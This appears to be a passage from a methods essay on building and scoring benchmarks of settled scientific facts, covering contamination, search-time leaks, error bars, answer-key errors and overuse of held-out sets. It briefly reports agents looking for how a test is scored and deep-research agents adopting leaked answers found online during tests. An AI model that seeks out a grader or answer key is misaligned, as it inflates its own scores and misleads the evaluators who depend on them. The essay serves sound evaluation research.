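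The institute's later arrangements are stricter in places. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, at the time of its tests, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the main tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest group, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and the institute held out the other 20 entirely. The institute also has a separate collection of unsolved problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. It charges for access to the programs that check solutions to these problems, and promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively to one company.

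A builder of a settled-fact set can use a simpler rule: no developer sees any item, no matter who pays for the work. Funders receive the scores, and contributors learn who the funders are before they write anything. The builder puts these terms in a contract and logs everyone who opens the files, because nobody will remember a year later who did.

### Items newer than the model

A model can't have been trained on anything published after its training cut-off, the date of the latest material in its training data. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) applies this principle to 45 papers on materials, all less than six months old, whose findings models had to predict without web access. Software compared the predictions with the papers' conclusions and combined accuracy and coverage into an F1 score. Given only the topic and research question, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70.

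That is surprisingly high for results the model had supposedly never seen. The model may be good at extrapolating from older work. The research questions may also have hinted at the findings, because GPT-5 wrote them from the full text of each paper in the same step that extracted the results. And results are sometimes public before the paper's publication date, since many authors post a preprint or give a talk first. A date filter reliably keeps an item's wording out of training data, but it is much less reliable at keeping out the fact being tested.

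Claims in new papers also fail any sensible threshold for being settled. A builder could instead use claims that became settled only recently, but a model's training data will usually include the earlier evidence. For example, a model with a training cut-off at the end of 1995 could have been trained on the Finnish beta-carotene trial and would have lacked only the American one. The best recently settled claims are those where later evidence reversed the earlier findings. A model with a cut-off at the end of 1993 would have been trained mainly on studies in favour of beta-carotene, and it could hardly have reached "no" by repeating them.

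Reversals are rare, and each item becomes unusable once developers train the next model. If a field settles 40 claims a year and a model's training cut-off is six months before the test, only about 20 items qualify, which is enough to identify a very bad model but too few to rank two good ones.

### Results withheld until predictions are in

Structural biologists have been running a test without this problem since 1994. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. The sequence of a chain is easy to obtain, but working out its shape takes a difficult experiment. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests how well people and programs can predict the shape from the sequence. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the design:

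1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have not yet released.
2. The organisers publish the sequences.
3. Research groups submit their predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results, without knowing who made which prediction.

In the 2026 round, CASP usually gives automatic servers 72 hours to submit predictions and groups with human experts two weeks. Laboratories that offer structures must not reveal them until predictions close, including in preprints, conference abstracts or pictures on a web page. CASP also asks for at least a month between a laboratory offering a structure and releasing it.

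In CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, the question is public from the start and only the answer is secret, for a few weeks. Nobody has to guard a file for years or trust a company's account of its training data. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that AlphaFold2 often came close to the accuracy of experiments in 2020. This result, the contest's most famous, was easy to believe because the program could not have looked up the structures. The contest can also show a lack of progress, and CASP reports that the 2024 results suggest a plateau in some areas.

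The contest depends heavily on goodwill. According to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries offered 103 unpublished structures for the 2024 round. The organisers received more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups, and assessors worked through 101 targets. Each target can be used for only one round, because its structure is public afterwards.

In a similar effort by mathematicians, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems with known but unpublished solutions, let each system work for 24 hours in early October, and then released the human solutions. The best system solved nine. Thirty expert reviewers took two days to grade the answers, and the next round will need new problems.

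The design doesn't transfer easily to settled facts. A good experiment nearly settles a protein's structure, so one unpublished result can serve as the answer, but one unpublished clinical trial isn't enough. A builder could collect predictions before a trial is published and score them only after a second trial confirms the result, but for beta-carotene that would have meant waiting two years for a single item. Replication results that researchers are still withholding are a more promising source of items.

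### SFBench: claims that nobody had written before

If the builder can't wait for new results, specialists can write new claims. SFBench, published in June 2026 by Costello and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, came out of a DARPA programme to develop software that judges whether scientific claims are feasible. A claim counts as feasible if a skilled team with enough resources could achieve it using current knowledge and technology.

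Ten specialists wrote 197 claims in materials science: 61 on lightweight alloys for aircraft and spacecraft, 60 on thin-film semiconductors, 47 on lithium-ion batteries and 29 on the A15 family of superconductors. Each claim has a score from −2 to +2 and a written explanation. A score of +2 means the specialist is 95% confident that the claim is feasible, −2 means 95% confident that it isn't, and 0 means there is no strong argument either way. The claims are spread roughly evenly across the five scores, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the same one.

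One claim is that researchers have made an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum with the A15 structure that superconducts at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin. The specialist scored it −2. Up to 80% of the alloy would be iron, cobalt and nickel, which are magnetic at that temperature, and magnetism tends to break up the electron pairs that ordinary superconductivity depends on. A model that has never read about this alloy can still reach the answer by combining these well-known facts.

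A second specialist then scored each claim. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.56. The weighting squares the distance between two scores, so a disagreement between −2 and +2 counts 16 times as much as one between +1 and +2. When one specialist thought a claim feasible and the other did not, the claim's author revised the wording, and sometimes the score, and the second specialist scored it again. This raised agreement to 0.74. The 0.56 is the better measure of independent agreement, because by the second round the authors had seen the other specialists' comments.

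Costello and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, without web search. Newer models did better, but none agreed with the specialists as well as the specialists agreed with each other. The results were fairly repeatable. Across three runs of the same model, Krippendorff's alpha (a similar measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect) was 0.91 for o1, 0.81 for o3 and 0.90 for GPT-5. All three models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

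The team also argues that a benchmark must state when specialists assessed its claims, because a new technique can make an infeasible claim feasible. One date can cover the whole collection. A fair test should use only information available on that date. The tester is responsible for enforcing this, which is hard when a model's training data is secret.

SFBench uses the first of the three arrangements above, in which developers run the test themselves. Its claims, scores and explanations are all online, so anyone who tests a model trained after SFBench appeared should treat the whole set as potentially contaminated.

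It would also need changes to serve as a set of settled facts. The team treats feasibility as an opinion, and a score of +1 or 0 indicates doubt. The specialists found it much easier to write infeasible claims than feasible ones, because they could push a known material past the point where it fails. Their new feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to confirm without an experiment. A builder who wants new claims that are also settled will probably have more negative items than positive ones.

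### Is new wording enough?

For some of SFBench's claims, a specialist took a claim from a recent paper and altered it to make it more or less feasible. Although the wording is new, much of the science behind these claims is already published, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that finding the original paper would probably help a model with them.

A clearer case comes from FrontierMath, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved a private Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently used a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. A useful part of the solution had been public for years, even though neither the problem's wording nor its answer had leaked and the author had presumably looked for earlier work.

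Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe contamination in mathematics as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it combines known results in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. They add that testing under controlled conditions doesn't solve this problem, and that it can be hard to tell where a particular solution falls on the spectrum.

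Rewording the questions in a set of settled facts is enough if the score is meant to show whether a model states established science correctly. New wording stops the model from matching the text of the test, and knowing the fact is what the user wants. It does very little if the score is meant to show that a model can weigh evidence, because the model can remember the conclusion. The answer to the beta-carotene question, "no", is in hundreds of published papers, so a model could recall it however the question was worded.

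A partial remedy is to ask about a consequence that nobody has written down, as the alloy claim does. The answer then rests on an argument from settled facts instead of direct evidence. Such arguments can fail, as did the one that beta-carotene pills would be beneficial because vegetables are. These items belong in a separate section, with their own score.

### Testing for contamination

The most direct check is to look for the test's text in the training data. Outsiders rarely have the data, so they search the web. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine to look up the questions of six multiple-choice tests, then checked whether Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained the resulting pages. It found between 1% and 47% of the items, depending on the test. The searches cost about $900.

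Finding an item online doesn't prove that it raised a model's score. Models did significantly better on the contaminated items in two of the tests, ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A web search also misses data that developers bought or commissioned. A simple text match misses paraphrases and translations, and it can't detect whether the fact itself has leaked, because a source can state the same fact in different words.

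Another check is to rewrite the items and see whether the score falls. Epoch AI reports that after GPT-5.2 Pro solved one of the mathematician Joel Hass's FrontierMath problems, he proposed a harder version, and the model solved that too. This is good evidence that it hadn't memorised the answer, though only for one problem. Across a whole set, a fall in score is harder to interpret, because rewriting can change how hard the questions are. The builder therefore also needs to rewrite items newer than the training cut-off, which the model can't have memorised, to see how much of the fall comes from rewriting alone. If a model's score drops from 88% to 80% on the rewritten test set and by 7 points on the rewritten newer items, contamination explains very little of the fall. The check also misses contamination by paraphrase, since a model trained on many versions of a question will be able to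 answer another.

The third check compares a model's performance on items its developer may have seen with its performance on items the developer hasn't seen. On the main tiers of FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had held out. Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 points either way, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with an advantage of 20 points. OpenAI could see the problem statements in both groups, so the comparison can't detect any benefit from knowing the questions.

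On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see, solving 10 of those 20 (50%) but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (18%). Epoch AI read this as "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair, but the result doesn't rule over-fitting out. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems are probably easier. Results from an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, are consistent with this, since five of the eight problems it solved were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If the held-out problems are easier by 30 or 40 percentage points, that difference could hide a considerable advantage on the problems OpenAI could see.

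The comparison would be more useful if the builder split the items at random before anyone saw them, so that the groups differed in difficulty only by chance. It would also help to run other companies' models on both groups. If those models do 45 points worse on the exposed items and the funder's model does only 30 points worse, the exposed items are harder for all the models, but the funder's model has an unexplained 15-point advantage on them.

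### Leaks during the test

A model with a web search tool can find a test item online even if the item was never in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on six medical tests. They recorded three kinds of leak in Tongyi Deep Research, an open system whose searches they could inspect step by step. In the mildest, the search results include links to a test or to a site that hosts exam questions. In the next, the system opens a page containing the question or its source passage without the answer. In the worst, the page has both the question and the answer.

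The rate depended heavily on the test. The system found an explicit answer for 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. It found one for 8% of the questions in the medical parts of MMLU and 1% to 3% of those in the other four tests, including 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These rates are probably a little low, because the automatic detector caught 83% of the leaks on the one test where people checked for missed cases.

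Once the system had found a leaked answer, it usually adopted it. On MedMCQA, its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before such a leak and 79% one step later, though the first figure is low partly because the team counted a step with no answer as wrong. Milder leaks had no consistent effect on accuracy.

The effect on the overall score is less certain. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the system's 24.8% score on all 149 questions and its 20.8% score on those where the search results showed no sign of a test. But the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and the system found explicit answers to only 3 of the 149. Even if it would otherwise have missed all three, those answers raised its score by only 2 points.

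The same comparison gives the opposite result on MedMCQA, where the system did better on questions without a leak. This is probably because it answers easy questions after one or two searches, so it has fewer chances to find a leaked answer. Web access raised its score on this test from 72% to 87%, and it got about 95% of the questions with leaked answers right. If it would have got 72% of those questions right without the leaks, the leaks account for roughly 5 of the 15 points gained.

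A high leak rate can also make almost no difference to the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Step Deep Research had a leak rate of 9% on the same questions, and Valyu, which seems to search selected sources such as medical journals, had no leaks. But Valyu's rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of journal articles. Restricting the search to reputable sources doesn't help if the test came from those sources.

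The obvious precaution is to block the sites that host test questions. In an earlier study, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks by matching web addresses against Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. Wang and colleagues point out that this misses forums, study sites and question banks. They recommend running every system on the same closed collection of documents, publishing the full record of each search and restricting access to the test questions. A closed collection makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how a system performs on the open web, where people will use it.

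If the items are private, the model can't find a page with the question and answer, so an evaluator can reasonably let it search the web. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath and treats looking up published papers as legitimate. But the search queries contain pieces of the questions, so each run with web access reveals some of the wording to a search company. An evaluator can limit this exposure by using a separate batch of items for these runs and retiring it after a few of them. Evaluators have also seen agents look for how a test is scored, so the answer key and marking software should be on a machine the model can't reach.

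Blocking access to the fact itself is harder. The team that tested models against Cochrane's conclusions blocked the review, which makes sense when the task is to combine the underlying studies. For the beta-carotene item, an evaluator would have to block the two trials, the Cochrane review, the National Cancer Institute, the European and American advisory bodies and every later paper that mentions them. It is more practical to run the set twice, once without web access and once with it. A model that answers "yes" without access and "no" with it has learned the wrong answer but can find the right one, which may be enough for a scientist who always leaves the search tool on.

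## Scoring a model and reading the score

Suppose a model takes a 300-item set without web access and gets 270 items right, or 90%. The standard error of a proportion *p* on *n* items is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model answers 90% of 300 test items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 86.6% to 93.4%.

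*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unwritten pool. The confidence interval around a model's score describes its likely accuracy across that pool. For a set of settled facts, the pool is roughly the other claims that would have met the same threshold for being settled, so the interval doesn't describe accuracy on claims still in dispute.

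Some of the noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The tester should average the scores for each question before calculating the confidence interval. Treating 300 questions answered four times as 1,200 separate questions would make the interval far too narrow.

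The formula breaks down for a perfect run, because it gives an interval of zero width. A better approach is to find the highest error rate *r* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 1.0%

A model with no errors in 300 independent items could still be wrong about 1% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same figure. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that gives the scientifically correct answers should lose about 15 marks, so a perfect score probably means the model was exposed to the answer key or learned the same mistakes.

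### Items that share a source

The builder may have taken three items from each of 100 systematic reviews. A model that has misread one of those reviews will probably miss more than one of its items, so the 300 items carry less information than 300 unrelated ones. For clusters of equal size *m*, the usual correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between marks on items from the same source. With three items per review and ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.4, and the margin on a score of 90% grows from 3.4 points to 4.8. If the items in each review always stand or fall together, the margin is 5.9 points, the same as for 100 items.

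Miller calculated the correction for three public tests, using results from Anthropic's models. It barely changed the standard error on one reading test, RACE-H, but tripled it on another, DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. The same correction applies when no errors are found. *VeRA* (2026) reports that experts found no errors in 209 automatically generated variants of mathematics problems. If the variants were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.4%, but they came from only 149 families of related problems, and counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

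Testers often skip these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the 300-item set, the real margin would be between 6 and 9 points.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A gets 276 of the 300 items right (92%) and model B gets 264 (88%). Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 4 points with a margin of 4.8, which could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions, and the tester can do better by comparing them item by item:

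| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 258 | 18 |
| A wrong | 6 | 18 |

The 276 items that both models get right or both get wrong don't help decide which model is better. Of the other 24, A alone is right on 18 and B alone on 6. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In Miller's formula, each item scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, and the standard error is calculated from the spread of those scores. The formula gives a margin of 3.2 points, so the interval for A's lead runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points.

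Pairing helps only when the models tend to miss the same items. If only A had been right on 36 items and only B on 24, with no item that both missed, each model's total would have been unchanged, but the margin of error would have been 5 points. The tester therefore needs the item-level marks and can't make the comparison from two published percentages.

With ten models there are 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about two would look different even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, corrects for this across every pair, not just those a tester wants to report. Under Holm's method, one of the two it offers, the comparison with the strongest evidence of a difference needs a p-value of about 0.001 or less, so the 18 to 6 result would not be significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on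 a Shared Evaluation* (2026) starts instead with a single test of whether the models differ at all.

The smallest difference the set can detect is worth working out before the test. If two models disagree on 8% of 300 items, their true accuracies must differ by about 4.6 points for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many items, which for settled facts means four times as many hours of specialists' work.

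### What errors in the answer key do to the score

All of these intervals assume that the key is right. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *e* the share of listed answers that are wrong, and *q* the chance that the model, when it is wrong on an item with a wrong key, gives the same wrong answer as the key. The model can earn a mark in two ways. It can be right on an item with a sound key, which happens with probability a × (1 − e), or it can be wrong in the same way as the key, with probability (1 − a) × e × q. So

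observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)·e·q

With a = 0.95, e = 0.18 and q = 0.3, the score is 0.779 + 0.003, or about 78%. The value of e here is roughly the rate at which experts disagreed with the listed answers in the later audit of Humanity's Last Exam. With e = 0.05, the same model scores about 90%.

| True accuracy | Score with no key errors | Score with 5% key errors | Score with 18% key errors |
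| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.3% | 78.2% |
| 85% | 85% | 81.0% | 70.5% |

The value of q hardly matters for a good model, because the second term is small. On yes-or-no items q is always 1, and the model with 95% true accuracy and 18% key errors would still score only 79%. Key errors also shrink differences between models, so the 10-point gap between the last two rows becomes 7.7 points in the final column.

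It is tempting to run the formula backwards and publish a corrected score:

a = (observed − e·q) ÷ (1 − e − e·q)

This works badly unless the builder knows e precisely. With an observed score of 78% and q = 0.3, the corrected accuracy is 89% if e, the key's error rate, is 13%, but an impossible 101% if e is 23%. An audit of 200 or 300 items leaves e uncertain over a range about that wide. Fixing the wrong keys is a much better use of the specialists' time.

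The formula assumes that a model is just as likely to be right on items with wrong keys as on the rest. That is often false for scientific facts, because models and key writers tend to share mistakes. For example, two models might each be right on 95% of the sound items in a set with 5% key errors. The first gives the correct answer to every item with a wrong key, so its true accuracy is 95.3%, but it scores 90.3%. The second has learned the textbook mistake behind most of the wrong keys. It repeats the key's answer on 80% of those items and is right on the others, so its true accuracy is 91.3%, but it scores 94.3%. The less accurate model scores 4 points higher, and adding more items of the same kind would not change that.

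Models also share mistakes with one another, so a majority of them can't be trusted to correct the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looks at cybersecurity tests and flags every question for which at least half the models chose the same answer instead of the listed one. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked 998 of these and found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. For *MMGist* (2026), a set of questions about images, people checked 695 items that none of 12 models had answered correctly and found 27.8% defective. Both results fit the advice to treat failure as a reason to recheck an item, not as proof that it is defective.

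Errors in the answer key tend to be among the items a model misses. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that one researcher checked 50 trivia questions by hand, half marked right and half marked wrong. Three had wrong reference answers, all in the half marked wrong. The sample is tiny, but the formula predicts the same pattern, and the problem gets more serious as models improve. A model that is truly right 60% of the time misses 120 of 300 items, and a dozen wrong keys change that count little. A model that is truly right 98% of the time misses only 6, so the dozen wrong keys account for most of its apparent errors.

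*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses statistical signals to find flawed test questions. According to the Stanford AI Lab, up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are flawed. When the researchers revised the questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second place.

### Near the ceiling: GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 graduate-level science questions described earlier, has reached this stage. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.0% for Astra. Its table also lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 93.7%, and Claude Fable 5 at 92.6%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent runs, supports the top result, with Astra scoring 96.3% and 96.1% in two settings.

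Each question is worth half a point, so Astra missed about 8. It leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by between one and two questions and Claude Fable 5.1 by about five. Even in the case most favorable to Astra, where it got five questions right that Fable missed and Fable got none right that Astra missed, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. Two or three errors in the answer key could change the order of the top models.

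Nobody seems to have published a full expert audit of the GPQA Diamond questions, and there is only thin evidence of how many have wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a statistical screen to 165 of the questions and flags 6, typically because weaker models guess while stronger ones settle on the same answer, one the key marks wrong. A wrong key would produce that pattern, but so would a convincing wrong option, which GPQA's writers were trying to include. The researchers count all 165 keyed answers as correct because non-experts can't judge them, so the 6 flagged questions may have wrong keys but don't establish an error rate.

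*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious Diamond items. The check found independent support for the view that one item's listed answer is wrong. Another item was ambiguous, and the third lists the same wrong option twice.

*Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned Daily News summary that doesn't name the auditor, gives a much higher figure. It reports that up to 12% of the questions in GPQA and two other tests are broken, and that this is why the best models seemed stuck at 92 or 93% on Diamond. Models have since passed that level. Astra missed about 8 questions, so it must have picked the listed answer on any other broken ones. That is quite possible when a question has two defensible answers, but less so when the key is simply wrong. Without the shared mistakes described above, a score of 96% would be hard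 to reconcile with more than about 4% of the keys being wrong.

So the key's error rate is probably above zero and below 4%. The gap between Astra and a perfect score is also 4%, and some unknown part of it is due to errors in the key. Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI, which runs its own model tests, says in *GPQA Diamond* that it no longer uses the test for new releases.

Once the best models miss only a few items in a settled-fact set, evaluators should stop ranking them by total score. Specialists can instead review every miss, without knowing which answer is the model's, and report how many were real mistakes. The builder should also publish the ceiling that label errors place on a meaningful score. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of telephone speech, does this well. It estimates from a hand-checked sample of 197 clips that 97.1% of its labels are right, and warns that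 a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors.

### Scoring probabilities

A scientist would like to know which of a model's answers to double-check, so it makes sense to ask the model for a probability as well as an answer. The usual penalty is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose three models each answer ten items and get nine right:

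| Stated confidence in every answer | Penalty for each right answer | Penalty for the wrong answer | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

A model that states the same confidence for every answer gets its best Brier score when that confidence equals its true success rate, which makes the score hard to game.

A model is *calibrated* if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. A model that answers every yes-or-no item with "50%" is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set, with a Brier score of 0.25, but its answers give the user no information. Calibration is also hard to measure on a small set. If 40 of the 300 answers came with a stated confidence of 90%, the margin on the success rate in that group is about 9 points, so the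 tester couldn't tell a well-calibrated model from one that is right only 83% of the time.

Errors in the answer key can reward a model for understating its confidence. If 5% of the keys in a yes-or-no set are wrong, a model that is always right gets a Brier score of 0.050 when it states 100% confidence and a better score, 0.0475, when it states 95%. A developer who trained a model towards the better score would be teaching it to doubt established facts.

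### Scoring "I don't know"

Plain accuracy counts "I don't know" as an error, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) instead uses two numbers, *coverage* (the share of items the model answers) and *risk* (the share of those answers that are wrong).

Suppose model A answers all 300 items and gets 270 right, while model B answers 240 and gets 228 right. A has 100% coverage and 10% risk, and B has 80% coverage and 5% risk. Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and the tester has to decide that. If a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points, then A leads 240 to 216 when c = 1, and B leads 192 to 180 when c = 3.

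The choice of c also determines when a model should answer. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. The tester should fix c in advance and state it in the prompt, since otherwise the test partly measures whether the model has guessed the marking scheme. "I don't know" needs to be a separate option from "uncertain", which is a claim about the evidence and may be the right answer.

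Letting a model abstain reduces its risk only if its confidence correlates with whether it is right. Abdaljalil and colleagues ran six models through a system that scores confidence by comparing each claim with the evidence, and they conclude that abstaining often halves the risk. But at 80% coverage, risk on SciFact falls only from about 60% to about 50%. On PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from medical abstracts, risk at the same coverage rises slightly for all six models, so the system was discarding answers that were a little more likely to be right than the ones it kept.

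In the same paper, switching off the evidence check made the system fall back on a noncommittal default. It then scored 100% on SciFact, presumably because every claim in the sample had that label. The paper calls this result meaningless, but a tester who hadn't first worked out the score for giving the same answer every time might have mistaken it for success.

### Scoring answers on an ordered scale

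For items with graded labels, exact matches are a poor measure, because a near miss counts the same as a complete reversal. Costello and colleagues therefore score SFBench, with its scale from −2 to +2, by quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between model and key) ÷ (average squared distance expected by chance)

The chance figure is the average squared distance when the model's scores are paired with the key's at random. Suppose a test has ten claims, two at each of the five levels. One model matches the key on six claims and is one step off on the other four, but still uses each level twice. Its average squared distance is 0.4 and the chance figure is 4, so its kappa is 0.90. Another model matches the key on eight claims but gives −2 to a claim the key scores +2, and +2 to one the key scores −2. Its average squared distance is 3.2, so its kappa is only 0.20 despite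 having more exact matches. A model that answers 0 every time gets a kappa of zero.

Kappa is misleading when nearly all the labels are the same, which is why the SFBench team spread its claims over the levels. Suppose nine of ten claims are at +2 and one is at +1, and a model also gives nine +2s and one +1 but puts the +1 on the wrong claim. The model matches the key on eight claims and is one step off on the other two, yet its kappa is −0.11, which is worse than chance. A set of settled facts will often be lopsided like this, so a tester who uses kappa should first check the spread of labels and report the average distance alongside kappa.

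### How repeated use wears out the set

A held-out set loses value each time somebody uses its score to make a choice, even if no item enters the training data. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the 300 items, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and releases the one that scores highest. If the versions' scores varied independently, the winner would score about 93.2% on average, and the extra 3.2 points would all be luck. Versions of one model miss many of the same items, which reduces the effect, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their marks, the winner's score would still be inflated by about 2.3 points.

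A milder form is common in published results. OpenAI's table, for instance, gives each model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort. On a test where the leading models are a question or two apart, even that much choice can affect their ranking.

Someone could extract the answer key from scores alone. If the items are yes-or-no and the evaluator reports exact totals, a developer can submit a sheet of answers, change one, and see whether the total goes up or down. On a 300-item test, three hundred such changes reveal every answer. A developer who repeatedly tweaks a model and keeps whatever raises the score is doing a slow and noisy version of the same thing, even if unintentionally.

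The simplest remedy is to limit the number of runs. If the developer in the example could test only 4 versions, the expected inflation would fall from 2.3 points to about 1.3. The evaluator should also run the model itself, never accept a sheet of answers, and report only the total. Perhaps it should announce a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by more than the margin of error. Reporting only the total conflicts with publishing every model's mark on every item, which outsiders need for paired comparisons and for trying other weights. A reasonable compromise is to publish the item-level marks for each batch of items after retiring it.

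The other remedy is a reserve, a random part of the set that nobody uses during development. With a small set, comparing the reserve score with the working score is an unreliable way to detect inflation. If a model scores 93% on 300 working items and 90% on 100 reserve items, the margin of error on the gap is about 6.5 points, so a real 3-point inflation would usually go unnoticed. It is better to give developers the working score for their own use and publish only the reserve score, from one run per released model. The reserve also becomes less reliable with use, though much more slowly, because each run leads to at most one decision. The builder should log every run on both parts and note beside each published score how many runs came before it.

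## Updating the set when replications and registry results arrive

An entry in the answer key can be wrong when it is written, or it can become wrong later. SciFact's label on the CHEK2 claim was wrong from the start, because the cited study didn't support such a broad statement. A 2003 entry giving the neutron's lifetime as 886 seconds was a fair reading of the evidence until later experiments gave different values. Both entries need changing, but scores already published need different treatment in the two cases.

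A *correction* fixes an entry that already failed the set's own standard on the freeze date. Every score that depended on the entry was wrong when published, so the evaluator should re-mark the models' stored answers and replace the published scores. An *update* changes an entry because of evidence that appeared after the freeze date. The old scores still measure agreement with the consensus of that date, so they should stay on record beside the new ones. Overwriting them would penalize a model tested in 2024 for not knowing about a trial published in 2026.

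The freeze date settles most borderline cases. If a trial's results were in a registry before that date and the builder missed them, the change is a correction. Retractions are harder to classify. When a journal retracts a paper for fabricated data, the evidence was never sound, but other scientists may have had no way to know. The key records what experts could reasonably conclude at the freeze date, so a later retraction is better treated as an update.

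### How often reviewers change their verdict

Cochrane repeats many of its systematic reviews as new studies come out, so its archive gives some idea of how quickly medical answers change. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to turn each abstract into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, contains 1,535 questions that Cochrane reviewed more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of these, a third. Those 512 make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA, whose labels two people checked and corrected.

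One of the 512 questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wrote that large, properly randomised trials were still needed, so the verdict was "not enough information". In 2019 the verdict changed to "supported" because they concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk in children who have already had an infection, though the benefit may be small and comes with more antibiotic resistance.

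One third of the verdicts changed, but the antibiotics question shows why that figure exaggerates the problem for anyone maintaining an answer key. In 2011 there was no answer to list, so the 2019 review didn't overturn one. The totals for each verdict show that, of the 512 questions whose verdict changed, 237 went from "not enough information" to an answer, 160 went from an answer to "not enough information", and 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

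| Change between reviews | Questions | Share of the 1,535 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No answer to an answer | 237 | 15.4% |
| An answer to no answer | 160 | 10.4% |
| One answer to its opposite | 115 | 7.5% |
| No change in verdict | 1,023 | 66.6% |

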